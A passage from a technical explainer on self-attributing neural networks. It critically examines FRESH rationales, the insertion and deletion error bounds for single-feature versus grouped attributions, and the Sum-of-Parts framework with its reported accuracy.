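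At this point, an optional extractor can replace the rule. It is another BERT model, trained to mark the same tokens that the rule would choose. Training it didn't improve Jain and colleagues' results, but it lets developers add human rationales as extra training data. Jain and colleagues tried this on two datasets, and it helped slightly on one.

Finally, FRESH trains a new classifier on only the kept tokens and the original labels. Under the contiguous rule, this classifier receives "is very good" and might output a logit of 2.6, or a 93% probability that the review is positive. The top-$k$ rule requires a separate classifier, which would receive "thin very good" and might output a logit of 1.2, or 77%.

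If $S(x)$ is the set of tokens that the pipeline selects and $h$ is the final classifier, we can write FRESH as a SANN with one term:

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot h\bigl(x_{S(x)}\bigr).$$

The summation property is trivial with a single term. The locality property holds because $h$ receives nothing but the selected tokens.

However, the contributions don't agree with what happens when we edit the input. If we deleted "is very good", FRESH would pick a new rationale from the remaining words, perhaps "thin but", and the logit might become negative rather than drop to 0, as a contribution of 2.6 suggests. Even an edit outside the rationale can change the prediction. If we replace "thin" with "dreadful", "dreadful" may get the highest score and move the selected span.

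The scores don't need to explain the support model faithfully, so doubts about attention as an explanation don't affect the guarantee. But this also means a FRESH rationale explains only the final classifier. It doesn't establish how the support model, or any other model that uses the full text, makes its predictions.

### The original experiments

Jain and colleagues used five English datasets:

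- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains single sentences with positive or negative sentiment.
- AGNews contains short news articles on four topics.
- Evidence Inference contains abstracts of clinical trials, and the task is to determine how a treatment compared with an alternative.
- Movies contains long film reviews.
- MultiRC contains passages with a question and a proposed answer, which is true or false.

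They set the length of the rationales to match human ones where these existed, and to 20% of the text otherwise. The scores in the table are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. Each row shows the best average among the versions tested.

| | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 17 | 30 | 349 | 728 | 297 |
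| Share kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH performs nearly as well as a model given the full text. This is true for Movies and MultiRC, but on SST the score dropped by 9 points, probably because 20% of a 17-word sentence is only three or four words. FRESH did better than joint training on every dataset except AGNews. The comparison slightly favours FRESH because there were four versions of it to choose from and only two of each of the other two methods.

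Joint training was also much less reliable. Across five random seeds, the top-$k$ version of Lei and colleagues' model scored between 0.47 and 0.84 on SST, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The best joint run beat every FRESH run, which suggests that the weakness is in the training rather than the design. FRESH was not always stable either, as one version ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 on Evidence Inference.

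The comparison may understate what joint training can do. Jain and colleagues rebuilt both older models with BERT and trained only its top two layers. They acknowledge that this may not suit methods like that of Bastings and colleagues, which blank out words inside the network. Both models also tended to keep all of the text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues cut the rationales to the required length at test time. As a result, the predictors were tested on texts unlike those they were trained on.

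On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the final classifier also receives the complete query, such as the question and proposed answer. Jain and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does with the query alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.67 on MultiRC depends on the selected part of the passage.

They also tried fixing the total amount of text for the whole dataset and letting the length vary between documents. They say this made no significant difference, although their figures show a loss of 3 to 4 points on AGNews with contiguous spans.

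### Human judgements

To test whether the rationales make sense to people, Jain and colleagues replaced the final classifier with human readers. They took 100 texts each from Movies and MultiRC. For each rationale, they asked three crowd workers to guess the label from it and rate how easy it was to read, from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures are for the majority vote.

| Source of the rationale | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
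|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| Random span | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 3.63 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-$k$ | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |

Jain and colleagues describe the FRESH rationales as "reasonably plausible", but this is less impressive given how well people did with random spans. People shown a randomly placed span covering 30% of a film review guessed the label correctly 84% of the time. On MultiRC, the best FRESH rationales beat random spans by only 4 texts out of 100. People found contiguous spans easier to read, especially on MultiRC.

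### Later results

The choice of scoring method matters more than the original experiments suggest. When *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) repeated FRESH on SST with contiguous rationales, F1 ranged from about 78 to 87 depending on the scoring method, compared with 90 for the full text. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), FRESH with DeepLIFT scores did slightly better than the full text on Yelp reviews, 97.1 to 96.9.

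On MultiRC, You and colleagues measured an error rate of 38.6% for FRESH and 31.8% for the same kind of classifier with the full text. This gap of about 7 points is larger than the one-point difference in F1 that Jain and colleagues found, but the FRESH figure had an uncertainty of almost 4 points. (You and colleagues also converted many other post-hoc methods into FRESH-like models.)

Joint models can fail badly on texts unlike their training data. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) tested rationale models for film reviews on two other collections. A basic joint model reached an F1 of 85.3 on IMDB, which contains similar reviews, but only 45.3 on SST-2, whose texts are much shorter. Versions that learned to avoid shortcuts, which are accidental clues to the label, scored between 79 and 84 on SST-2.

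Later comparisons with human judgement are also mixed. *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023) found that BERT classified articles about as accurately from FRESH rationales as from the full text. But the overlap between FRESH and human rationales was not reliably different from the overlap between the first 350 characters of each article and human rationales. One likely reason is that FRESH picked scattered tokens while the annotators marked whole sentences. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that legal experts disagreed with two other extraction methods when these were applied to decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

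### What the guarantee covers

FRESH guarantees that the final classifier receives no tokens from the text except those in the rationale, however complex the classifier is and however poor the scores are. For instance, if a rationale contains no word that indicates a person's gender, the classifier could not have used such a word. But the support model received the whole text, so gender could still have affected which tokens it selected.

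Some similar systems lack this guarantee. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) studied language models that first classify a complete text and then pick out the words that supposedly justify the answer, so their prediction isn't limited to those words. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) extracts sentences from a report and passes them to a separate classifier, either alone or together with the full report. This system has the same guarantee as FRESH only when the classifier receives the extracted sentences alone.

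The guarantee doesn't explain why the pipeline chose these tokens. It would also hold for a classifier trained on randomly chosen tokens. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily say why FRESH selects a particular rationale. The selection depends on the support model, which is as opaque as any other deep network. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people interpret highlighted words as if a person had chosen them, and so assume reasons that may have played no part in the model's decision.

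The guarantee also does not show which of the selected tokens mattered. The classifier may ignore most of them, so *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) goes too far in claiming that limiting a classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the result. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) describes a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If the rationale also contains real praise, users will probably attribute the prediction to the praise and miss the error. A FRESH rationale for an average review in the Movies dataset has about 218 tokens and does not show how much the final classifier relied on each.

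The rationale also doesn't show how the classifier combines the tokens. Given "thin very good" and a logit of 1.2, a user can't tell whether "thin" lowered the logit, or whether the classifier connected "very" with "good" or with "thin". The user could run the classifier on subsets of the rationale to find which are enough for the same prediction. Three tokens have only 8 subsets, but a long rationale has too many to try, and Camburu considers it an open question whether there is a faster way to find the smallest sufficient subset.

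## What single-feature scores cannot express and what groups add

NAMs, BagNet and FRESH each restrict what a group can be, and they usually predict less accurately than networks without such restrictions. You et al. offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that one score per feature can't express how features work together, so a network built on such scores must make large errors, and that a few well-chosen groups can remove those errors completely.

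An input with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets that a user might add or remove, each with its own effect on the output. Single-feature scores are used to predict each effect by adding up the scores of the features in the subset. With 20 features, this means predicting 1,048,576 effects from 20 numbers. This works for a linear model, where the effects add up, but most functions are not additive.

### Insertion and deletion error

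You and colleagues measure how far the predicted effects are from the real ones. Let $f^*$ be the target, meaning the function that the network is supposed to learn. Let $x_S$ be the input $x$ with every feature outside the subset $S$ set to zero, and let $x_{\neg S}$ be the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. If $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of group $G_i$ at the input $x$, the two errors are

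$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i\Bigr|,$$

$$\mathrm{DelErr}(S) = \Bigl|f^*(x) - f^*(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \varnothing} \alpha_i\Bigr|.$$

Insertion starts from a blank input and adds the features in $S$. A group contributes only when all of its features are present. Deletion starts from the full input and removes the features in $S$, and a group loses its whole contribution when any of its features is removed. If every group contains a single feature, the contributions gained by insertion and those lost by deletion each sum to the total score of the features in $S$. The total insertion or deletion error is the sum of the errors for all $2^d$ subsets.

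The contributions stay fixed throughout. The network computes them once, at $x$, and does not run again on the masked inputs.

The 2023 version by You and colleagues compares the scores with the model's own output, so the error measures how well the two agree. The 2025 version compares them with the target instead, so the error also includes anything the network has failed to learn. If a network always outputs zero, with contributions of zero, the contributions match the output exactly, but the 2025 error is large for most targets. The calculations below are the same under either definition.

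### A product of features

The first example is the product $p(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The output is 1 only if every feature is 1, so deleting any non-empty subset of features from the all-ones input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

With two features, the scores would need to satisfy $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$, which is impossible. We can also show how large the error must be. An absolute value is never smaller than the number inside it, with either sign, so the three errors add up to at least

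$$(1 - \alpha_1) + (1 - \alpha_2) - (1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2) = 1.$$

The scores cancel, so no choice of scores can bring the total error below 1. Giving each feature a score of 1/2 reaches this minimum, with errors of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

For more features, symmetry helps. The product treats all features alike, so swapping the scores of two features leaves the total error unchanged. The total is also a convex function of the scores, which means that averaging several sets of scores never gives a total above the average of their totals. We can therefore average over all possible orderings of the features and assume that every feature has the same score $a$. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ subsets with $k$ features, so the total deletion error is

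$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\,|1 - ka|.$$

For $d = 3$, this is $3|1-a| + 3|1-2a| + |1-3a|$. The slope of the total changes only at $a = 1$, $1/2$ and $1/3$, where the total equals 5, 2 and 3, so the minimum is 2. The table continues the calculation.

| Features | Best score per feature | Minimum total error | Subsets | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
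| 4 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 9 | 32 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1/6 to 1/5 | 251 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1/11 to 1/10 | 184,755 | 1,048,576 | 0.18 |

The best score is always close to $2/d$, and the minimum simplifies to $\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$, where $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$ is half of $d$, rounded down.

Insertion is easy for the same function because, starting from a blank input, the output does not change until the last feature is added. Scores of zero are therefore correct for every subset except the full one, and the total insertion error is only 1.

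### Two overlapping products

To get a large insertion error, You et al. divide the features into three equal parts, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. They then add the product of the features in $S_1$ and $S_2$ to the product of those in $S_2$ and $S_3$, so the two products share the features in $S_2$.

The smallest case is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, which equals 2 when all three features are 1. Inserting $x_2$ alone has no effect, and neither does inserting $x_1$ and $x_3$ together. These two subsets make up the whole input, however, and inserting everything has an effect of 2. The errors for the three subsets add up to at least

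$$\alpha_2 + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_3) + (2 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3) = 2.$$

A score of 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for the other two features reaches this minimum.

For larger inputs, setting all scores to zero gives an upper bound on the minimum total error. The error on each subset is then the function's value on that subset. Each product equals 1 on the $2^{d/3}$ subsets that contain all of its features, since the other $d/3$ features can be present or absent. The two products together give a total error of $2 \cdot 2^{d/3} = 2^{d/3+1}$, so the minimum can't be higher than this.

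With six or more features, at least when $d$ is a multiple of three, no single-feature explanation of this function has a lower total insertion error than the one that gives every feature a score of zero.

### The linear program and its dual

You and colleagues find these minima by computer. Let $c_S$ be the real effect of a subset. The aim is to choose scores that minimise the sum of $|c_S - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i|$ over all subsets. Absolute values are awkward to optimise directly, so they introduce an extra variable $\beta_S$ for each subset and solve

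$$\min_{\alpha,\beta} \sum_S \beta_S \quad \text{such that} \quad \beta_S \ge c_S - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i \ \text{ and } \ \beta_S \ge \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i - c_S.$$

The two conditions force $\beta_S$ to be at least as large as the error, and minimising the sum makes the two equal. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the conditions are linear, and standard software can solve it. With 20 features it already has more than two million conditions.

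Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions provide limits for the original one. Here, the dual assigns each subset a weight $y_S$ between −1 and 1:

$$\max_{y} \sum_S y_S\,c_S \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{S \ni i} y_S = 0 \ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

The condition makes the scores cancel, as they did in the two hand calculations. For the product of two features, the weights were 1 for each single feature and −1 for the pair. For any weights that satisfy the conditions, $\sum_S y_S c_S$ is a lower bound on the total error, and the best weights make this bound equal to the minimum total error.

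For the overlapping products with six features, for instance, we can choose these weights:

- 1 for the seven subsets that have an effect.
- −7/16 for the 32 subsets that contain exactly one of the two features in $S_2$.
- 1/4 for the 16 subsets that contain neither of them.
- 0 for the other nine.

The weights cancel for every feature. Of the seven subsets with an effect, six have an effect of 1 and the full set has an effect of 2, so the bound is 8. Scores of zero give a total of 8, so they are optimal. Similar weights work for every larger multiple of three.

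### A conjecture that became a theorem on the poster

You et al. prove that the total error is at least as large as the value of the dual for any permitted weights. Because weights of zero are permitted and give a bound of zero, the theorems don't establish how fast the error grows, or even that it is positive. Those results come from solving the dual numerically.

They solved it for $d$ from 2 to 20 and fitted exponential curves to the results. The curve is roughly $e^{0.665d - 1.171} - 1.030$ for the deletion error of the product and $e^{0.198d + 1.332} + 4.778$ for the insertion error of the overlapping products. In the appendix, they conjecture that the growth remains exponential for larger $d$. In a footnote to the 2023 version, You and colleagues also say that they had proved the result only up to 20 features.

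You and colleagues omit this reservation from their poster, where they present as a theorem that per-feature SANNs "inherently cannot avoid exponential insertion and deletion errors".

The conjecture holds for these two functions. The binomial coefficient in the formula for the product is the largest of $d+1$ numbers that add up to $2^d$, so it is at least $2^d/(d+1)$, which grows exponentially. The total for the overlapping products is exactly $2^{d/3+1}$ when $d$ is a multiple of three and at least six, and this also grows exponentially. A linear target has no such error, although the poster's wording suggests that every per-feature SANN has this problem, whatever its target.

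One of the fitted curves also seems to contain a misprint. For six features, the insertion formula gives about 17, but scores of zero already achieve 8. Subtracting 4.778 instead of adding it gives about 7.7.

### Growing totals and shrinking averages

A total over all subsets can grow simply because there are more subsets. For the overlapping products with 18 features, the minimum total insertion error is 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of about 0.0005. Adding three features doubles the total but multiplies the number of subsets by eight, so the average falls.

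The average also shrinks for the product, though more slowly. You and colleagues consider squared errors as an alternative, for which the best score for each feature is $2/(d+1)$ and the minimum total is $2^d/(d+1) - 1$. The total again grows exponentially while the average falls towards zero.

Scores of 1/10 are still inaccurate for the removal of a single feature, which a user is more likely to ask about. They predict a drop of 0.1, but the output falls by 1. This error barely affects the average because only 20 of the million subsets contain a single feature. Most subsets of the 20 features contain about 10 of them, so the scores predict a total effect close to the correct value of 1.

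These scores also violate the summation property, since twenty scores of 1/10 add up to 2, but the output is 1. If we require the scores to add up to the output, the total deletion error is at least $2^{d-1} - 1$. To see why, split the features in the product into two nonempty subsets. If the scores in one add up to $s$, those in the other add up to $1 - s$. Deleting either subset changes the output by 1, so the two errors are $|1-s|$ and $|s|$, which add up to at least 1. Summing over all $2^{d-1} - 1$ such splits gives the bound.

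For 20 features, this is 524,287 instead of 184,755, and the average error stays close to 1/2 regardless of the number of features. A similar argument for the overlapping products shows that the average insertion error approaches 1, which is again half of the output. For SANNs whose output is correct at the given input, the problem is therefore worse than the minima of You and colleagues suggest.

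### Groups with no error

Groups can describe both functions exactly. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with all features equal to 1, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} each contribute 1. The table compares the real and predicted effects for every subset.

| Subset | Insertion: real | Insertion: predicted | Deletion: real | Deletion: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
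| {2} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All the errors are zero. Inserting features 1 and 3 completes neither group, so the prediction is 0, which is correct. Deleting feature 2 breaks both groups, so the prediction is a drop of 2, which is also correct.

The reason is that masking any feature in a product makes the whole product zero, while masking only other features leaves it unchanged. The rules for counting groups work the same way. You et al. use this to prove more generally that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups for zero insertion and deletion error. The features don't have to be 0 or 1, and terms that use the same features can share a group. For example, $3x_1^2x_2 + 2x_1x_2 - x_2x_3$ has three terms but needs only two groups. At $x = (1, 2, 3)$,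 the group {1, 2} contributes $6 + 4 = 10$ and the group {2, 3} contributes −6.

The number of groups needed depends on the terms, not on the number of features. Two groups are enough for the overlapping products, and You and colleagues stress in a blog post about the method that this number stays constant as the number of features grows.

### Attribution error and accuracy

In the abstract of the published paper, You and colleagues write that group-based SANNs can achieve "zero error and thus high performance". In the main text, they claim that per-feature SANNs can't model even simple polynomials. Neither claim follows from the theorems, because insertion and deletion errors don't measure accuracy.

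The coefficients of a SANN may depend on the whole input, so a per-feature SANN can compute the product exactly with the $F(x)/x_1$ trick:

$$f(x) = (x_2x_3\cdots x_d)\cdot x_1.$$

This network gives the right answer for every possible input. At the input where all features are 1, its contributions are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for everything else. Removing $x_2$ would lower the output by 1, but its contribution of 0 implies no change. The same error occurs for every other non-empty subset that leaves out $x_1$, so the explanation is wrong for almost half of all subsets, and the total deletion error is $2^{d-1} - 1$.

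The same kind of construction works for any target. The bounds limit how well a fixed list of scores can predict the effects of masking. They limit accuracy only if the contributions can't adapt to the rest of the input.

NAMs meet this condition because their coefficients are fixed and each term depends on one feature. For binary inputs, every masked input is also an ordinary input. If a NAM is correct for the blank input, its total insertion error at the all-ones input equals the sum of its prediction errors over all possible inputs. The bound for the overlapping products then applies directly to its accuracy.

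Even then, the effect on accuracy may be tiny. With 18 features, a NAM that always outputs zero is wrong on only 127 of the 262,144 possible inputs. It would be a bad model only if those inputs were common in the data. Exclusive-or is a clearer example of what NAMs can't represent, because the best additive model of it is no better than a constant.

The difficulty is that the features in a product interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others. You et al. describe it as a problem of "highly correlated" features, which is misleading because their theorems contain no data distribution, and correlation is defined only with respect to one. Correlation can make such a function easier to learn. If all the features were always equal in the data, the product would equal $x_1$, and a NAM could predict it perfectly from that feature alone.

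They suggest that earlier SANNs lose accuracy because BagNet's patches are too rigid, the groups in NAMs are too small and FRESH uses too few groups. This explanation is plausible for BagNet and NAMs, whose coefficients are fixed. It is less convincing for FRESH, which reads the whole text before it selects a group. A bound that assumes fixed groups doesn't limit the accuracy of a model that can choose a different group for each input.

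You and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they read as a statement about complex models. They consider their own result bleaker because it concerns such simple functions. Their description of the attribution problem is fair, and $x_1x_2$ is about as simple as an interaction can be.

### Zero error without an explanation

An explanation can also have zero error and still not be useful. For the product of all features, You et al. reach zero error with a single group that contains every feature, which is as uninformative as putting a whole black box into one atom. This may still be the best available summary of a pure product, since every feature is necessary.

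The single group does not work for every function. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, one group with a contribution of 2 predicts that inserting $x_1$ and $x_2$ has no effect, but the output rises by 1. The error measures can therefore detect some groups that are too large.

However, we can remove the error for any function by using enough groups. We first give each single feature a contribution equal to its effect when inserted alone. We then give each pair the contribution needed to correct the prediction for that pair, and continue with larger subsets. Once every subset has its own group, every insertion effect is correct. The deletion effects are then correct too, because deleting a set of features from the full input leaves the same masked input as inserting all the others.

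The important part of the theorem is therefore the number of groups, and this can be very large even for a simple rule. Consider a function that equals 1 if at least one of its features is 1. For two features, we can write it as

$$x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

With both features equal to 1, the contributions are 1 for {1}, 1 for {2} and −1 for {1, 2}. All three are needed because each feature alone has an effect of 1, and the pair's contribution must reduce the sum from 2 to 1. For $d$ features, every non-empty subset needs its own group, so five features need 31 groups and 20 features need more than a million.

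A person can understand "at least one of these is present" as easily as "all of these are present". The group rules suit "all" statements better, because a group counts during insertion only when it is complete. The theorem of You and colleagues still holds for "at least one" statements, since the polynomial has as many terms as groups, but the explanation is no longer short. How much groups help therefore depends on whether the function is a sum of a few products, and nobody knows in advance whether an image classifier or a language model has this form.

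### Finding the right groups

The theorem shows that good groups exist when the polynomial is known, but it doesn't show how to find them from data. The wrong groups can be no better than single-feature scores. Suppose we explain $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with the groups {2} and {1, 3}. Inserting either group alone has no effect, but inserting both has an effect of 2. The total insertion error is therefore at least 2, the same as for the best single-feature scores. You et al. acknowledge that groups must match the structure of the function and that there must be enough of them.

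Searching through all possible groups is infeasible for realistic inputs. If an image consists of 196 patches and each group contains 39 of them, there are more than $10^{41}$ possible groups. A network therefore has to learn which groups to use, but ordinary training gives it little guidance because the loss depends only on the output. A SANN with the single group {1, 2, 3} can match $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ on every input just as well as one with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training loss is zero in both cases, even though the second SANN gives the better explanation.

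Even when the groups are known, their contributions may not be unique, as with the pair terms of additive models. Park and colleagues blame this ambiguity for the instability of networks that fit such terms. Limiting the size and number of groups rules out some alternatives, but limits that are too tight also rule out the correct groups.

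## Learned groups: the Sum-of-Parts framework

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) learns which groups to use from ordinary labels, such as the class of each picture. It adds two trainable modules to an existing network, the backbone. For each input, the group generator proposes several groups of features. The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each group, and the group selector decides how much each prediction counts. The output is

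$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x).$$

Here $g_i$ is the mask for group $i$, and $g_i \odot x$ is the input with every feature outside the group set to zero. The atom $h(g_i \odot x)$ is the backbone's logit for this masked input, and $c_i$ is its coefficient.

The backbone stays frozen, and training changes only the two added modules. Developers can therefore start from an accurate pretrained network, whereas BagNet and NAMs need their own architectures. Weiqiu You and colleagues applied SOP to a vision transformer for photographs, a convolutional network for maps of matter in the universe, and BERT for text.

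### From attention scores to masks

The group generator begins with a copy of the backbone without its final layer, which turns each feature into a vector. (Training does adjust this copy.) An attention layer then compares every pair of vectors. If the rows of $E$ are the vectors, the attention scores are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\alpha\, E W_Q (E W_K)^{\top}\bigr),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $\alpha$ is a constant. The softmax makes the scores in each row positive, with a sum of 1. Each row is a candidate group.

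An ImageNet picture has 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, which gives 196 candidate groups. SOP uses 20 of them, taken from evenly spaced rows. In each row, it assigns 1 to the 39 highest-scoring patches (20%) and 0 to the rest. For photographs and text, SOP also applies a blur across neighbouring patches or tokens, so that the groups tend to form connected regions.

The masks contain only zeros and ones because multiplying a feature by a small number would not remove it. If SOP multiplied a patch by 0.01, its pattern would remain, only fainter, and the backbone might respond to it. The group generator could even learn to exploit this. The prediction would then seem to come from 39 patches but also depend on others, which would violate the locality property.

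### Sparsemax

The group selector computes a score for each group and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A softmax would give every group some weight, so a user would have to look at all 20. SOP uses sparsemax instead, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, designed so that some weights can be exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold $t$ from every score $s_i$ and replaces negative results with zero:

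$$c_i = \max(0,\, s_i - t), \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.5:

| Group | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

If one group's score is at least 1 above the next highest, that group gets all the weight. The gaps depend partly on a constant $\beta$ that multiplies all the scores. Tripling the scores in the table would raise the gap between the first two groups from 0.4 to 1.2, so the first group would get a weight of 1.

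The selector computes separate scores for each class by comparing a vector for the class with the backbone's internal vector for each masked input. You et al. suggest initialising the class vectors from the backbone's final layer. The initial scores are then calculated in nearly the same way as the logits, so the groups that most support a class start with the highest scores for that class.

### A prediction with three groups

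Suppose a picture of a beagle on a lawn has only ten patches, so that each group contains two. The generator proposes one group on the dog's head, one on its body and one on the grass. For two of the classes, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | "Beagle": logit | Weight | Contribution | "Golf ball": logit | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
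| Body | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **5.4** | | | **3.0** |

SOP predicts "beagle". The grass contributes nothing to the beagle logit, but it still played a part in the decision because it supplies the whole logit for "golf ball". It therefore contributes −3.0 to the difference between the beagle and golf ball logits.

The summation property holds, and the locality property holds for each atom given the mask. But the choice of mask can depend on the whole input, as in FRESH.

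SOP does not guarantee agreement. In a blog post about an earlier version, You and colleagues apply the rule from their theorems that an incomplete group contributes nothing, but in SOP an incomplete group can still contribute. If we blank out one of the two head patches and keep the masks and weights the same, the backbone still receives the other patch and might output 3.5 instead of 6.0. The beagle logit would then fall by 1.75, while the rule implies 4.2. In practice, the generator might also respond to the blank patch by choosing different groups.

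The weights also limit what SOP can express. Because they are never negative and add up to 1, the output is a weighted average of the backbone's predictions, so the beagle logit can't be higher than 6.0 however many parts of the picture look like a beagle. The zero-error result for groups therefore does not hold for SOP. That theorem assumes a network can use whatever atoms it needs, but SOP has to use the outputs of a frozen backbone. For $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with all features equal to 1, the contributions of {1, 2} and {2, 3} should add up to 2. Even a backbone that computes this function perfectly outputs 1 for each masked input, and any weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1.

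### Training past the cut-off

Keeping the top 20% of features blocks the gradient, as the zero-or-one masks of rationale models do. SOP gets around this with a scaling factor for each group, the attention on the selected features minus the attention on all the others:

$$\lambda_i = \sum_{j \in G_i} A_{ij} - \sum_{j \notin G_i} A_{ij}.$$

During training, SOP multiplies each group's contribution by its $\lambda_i$. Suppose the two head patches have attention scores of 0.30 and 0.22, and the other eight patches share the remaining 0.48. Then $\lambda_i$ is 0.04, and the head contributes 0.04 × 4.2 ≈ 0.17 to the beagle logit. If the picture shows a beagle, a higher logit reduces the loss, so training moves attention towards the two head patches. Moving 0.05 of attention to them raises $\lambda_i$ to 0.14 and the contribution to 0.59. If the group supports a wrong class, training moves attention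 away from it until another patch overtakes one of the two and the mask changes.

This is a form of trial and error. The factor treats all unselected patches alike, so it can discourage a bad group but can't indicate which patch would have been better. For regression, You and colleagues multiply the error by $-\lambda_i$ instead, so that an accurate group should attract more attention. (Their printed formula then squares the result, which would cancel the minus sign, so it is probably a misprint.)

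It is not entirely clear whether the factor disappears after training, because the paper's main text leaves it out of the prediction but the appendix includes it in the formula for the final output. This matters to readers of the explanation because a negative factor would reverse a group's contribution. For example, if attention is spread evenly, the selected 20% of features have 20% of the attention and the factor is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a group that supports "beagle" would count against that label.

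### Accuracy

You et al. tested SOP on three datasets. ImageNet-S is a version of ImageNet with object outlines for 919 classes. CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter, from which a network estimates two properties of the universe. MultiRC is a question-answering dataset also used in the FRESH experiments.

In the table, names ending in "-F" are post-hoc methods that You and colleagues converted into self-attributing models. Lower is better throughout.

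| Model | ImageNet-S (error rate) | CosmoGrid (mean squared error) | MultiRC (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone on the full input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| SOP | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| SHAP-F | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| LIME-F | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.475 |
| Grad-CAM-F | 0.455 | 0.036 | 0.485 |
| RISE-F | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.366 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | – | – |
| FRESH | 0.537 | – | 0.386 |

SOP had the lowest error of any self-attributing model on the two image tasks and tied for the lowest on MultiRC with RISE-F, which scores features by running the backbone on randomly masked inputs. SOP's lead over SHAP-F on the image tasks is small, and their reported uncertainty ranges overlap. The best argument for SOP is probably that no other method did well on all three tasks.

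SOP is still much less accurate than its own backbone, with almost three times the error on both image tasks. On ImageNet-S, it misclassified 27% of the pictures, compared with 10% for the backbone. A user who wants the explanation has to accept these extra mistakes, because the explanation describes SOP and not the backbone.

A self-attributing model can also reach competitive accuracy without learned groups. *Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shap* (2025) presents SASANet, a network whose attributions are Shapley values of its own output. In experiments on several public datasets, it performed better than earlier self-attributing models and about as well as black-box ones.

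### How fair the comparison is

Post-hoc scores don't make predictions, so You and colleagues used them to build a SANN with one term, like FRESH. They computed the scores for the backbone, kept the 20% of features with the highest scores, and ran the same backbone on that single group.

This puts the converted methods at a disadvantage. Each uses only 20% of the image, while SOP can combine up to 20 different groups of that size. SOP also trains its two modules on the task, so it can learn which masks suit the frozen backbone. Most of the converted methods have no such training. Those that run the backbone repeatedly, such as LIME and SHAP, were limited to 20 runs, as SOP was, but that is very few for estimating 196 separate scores.

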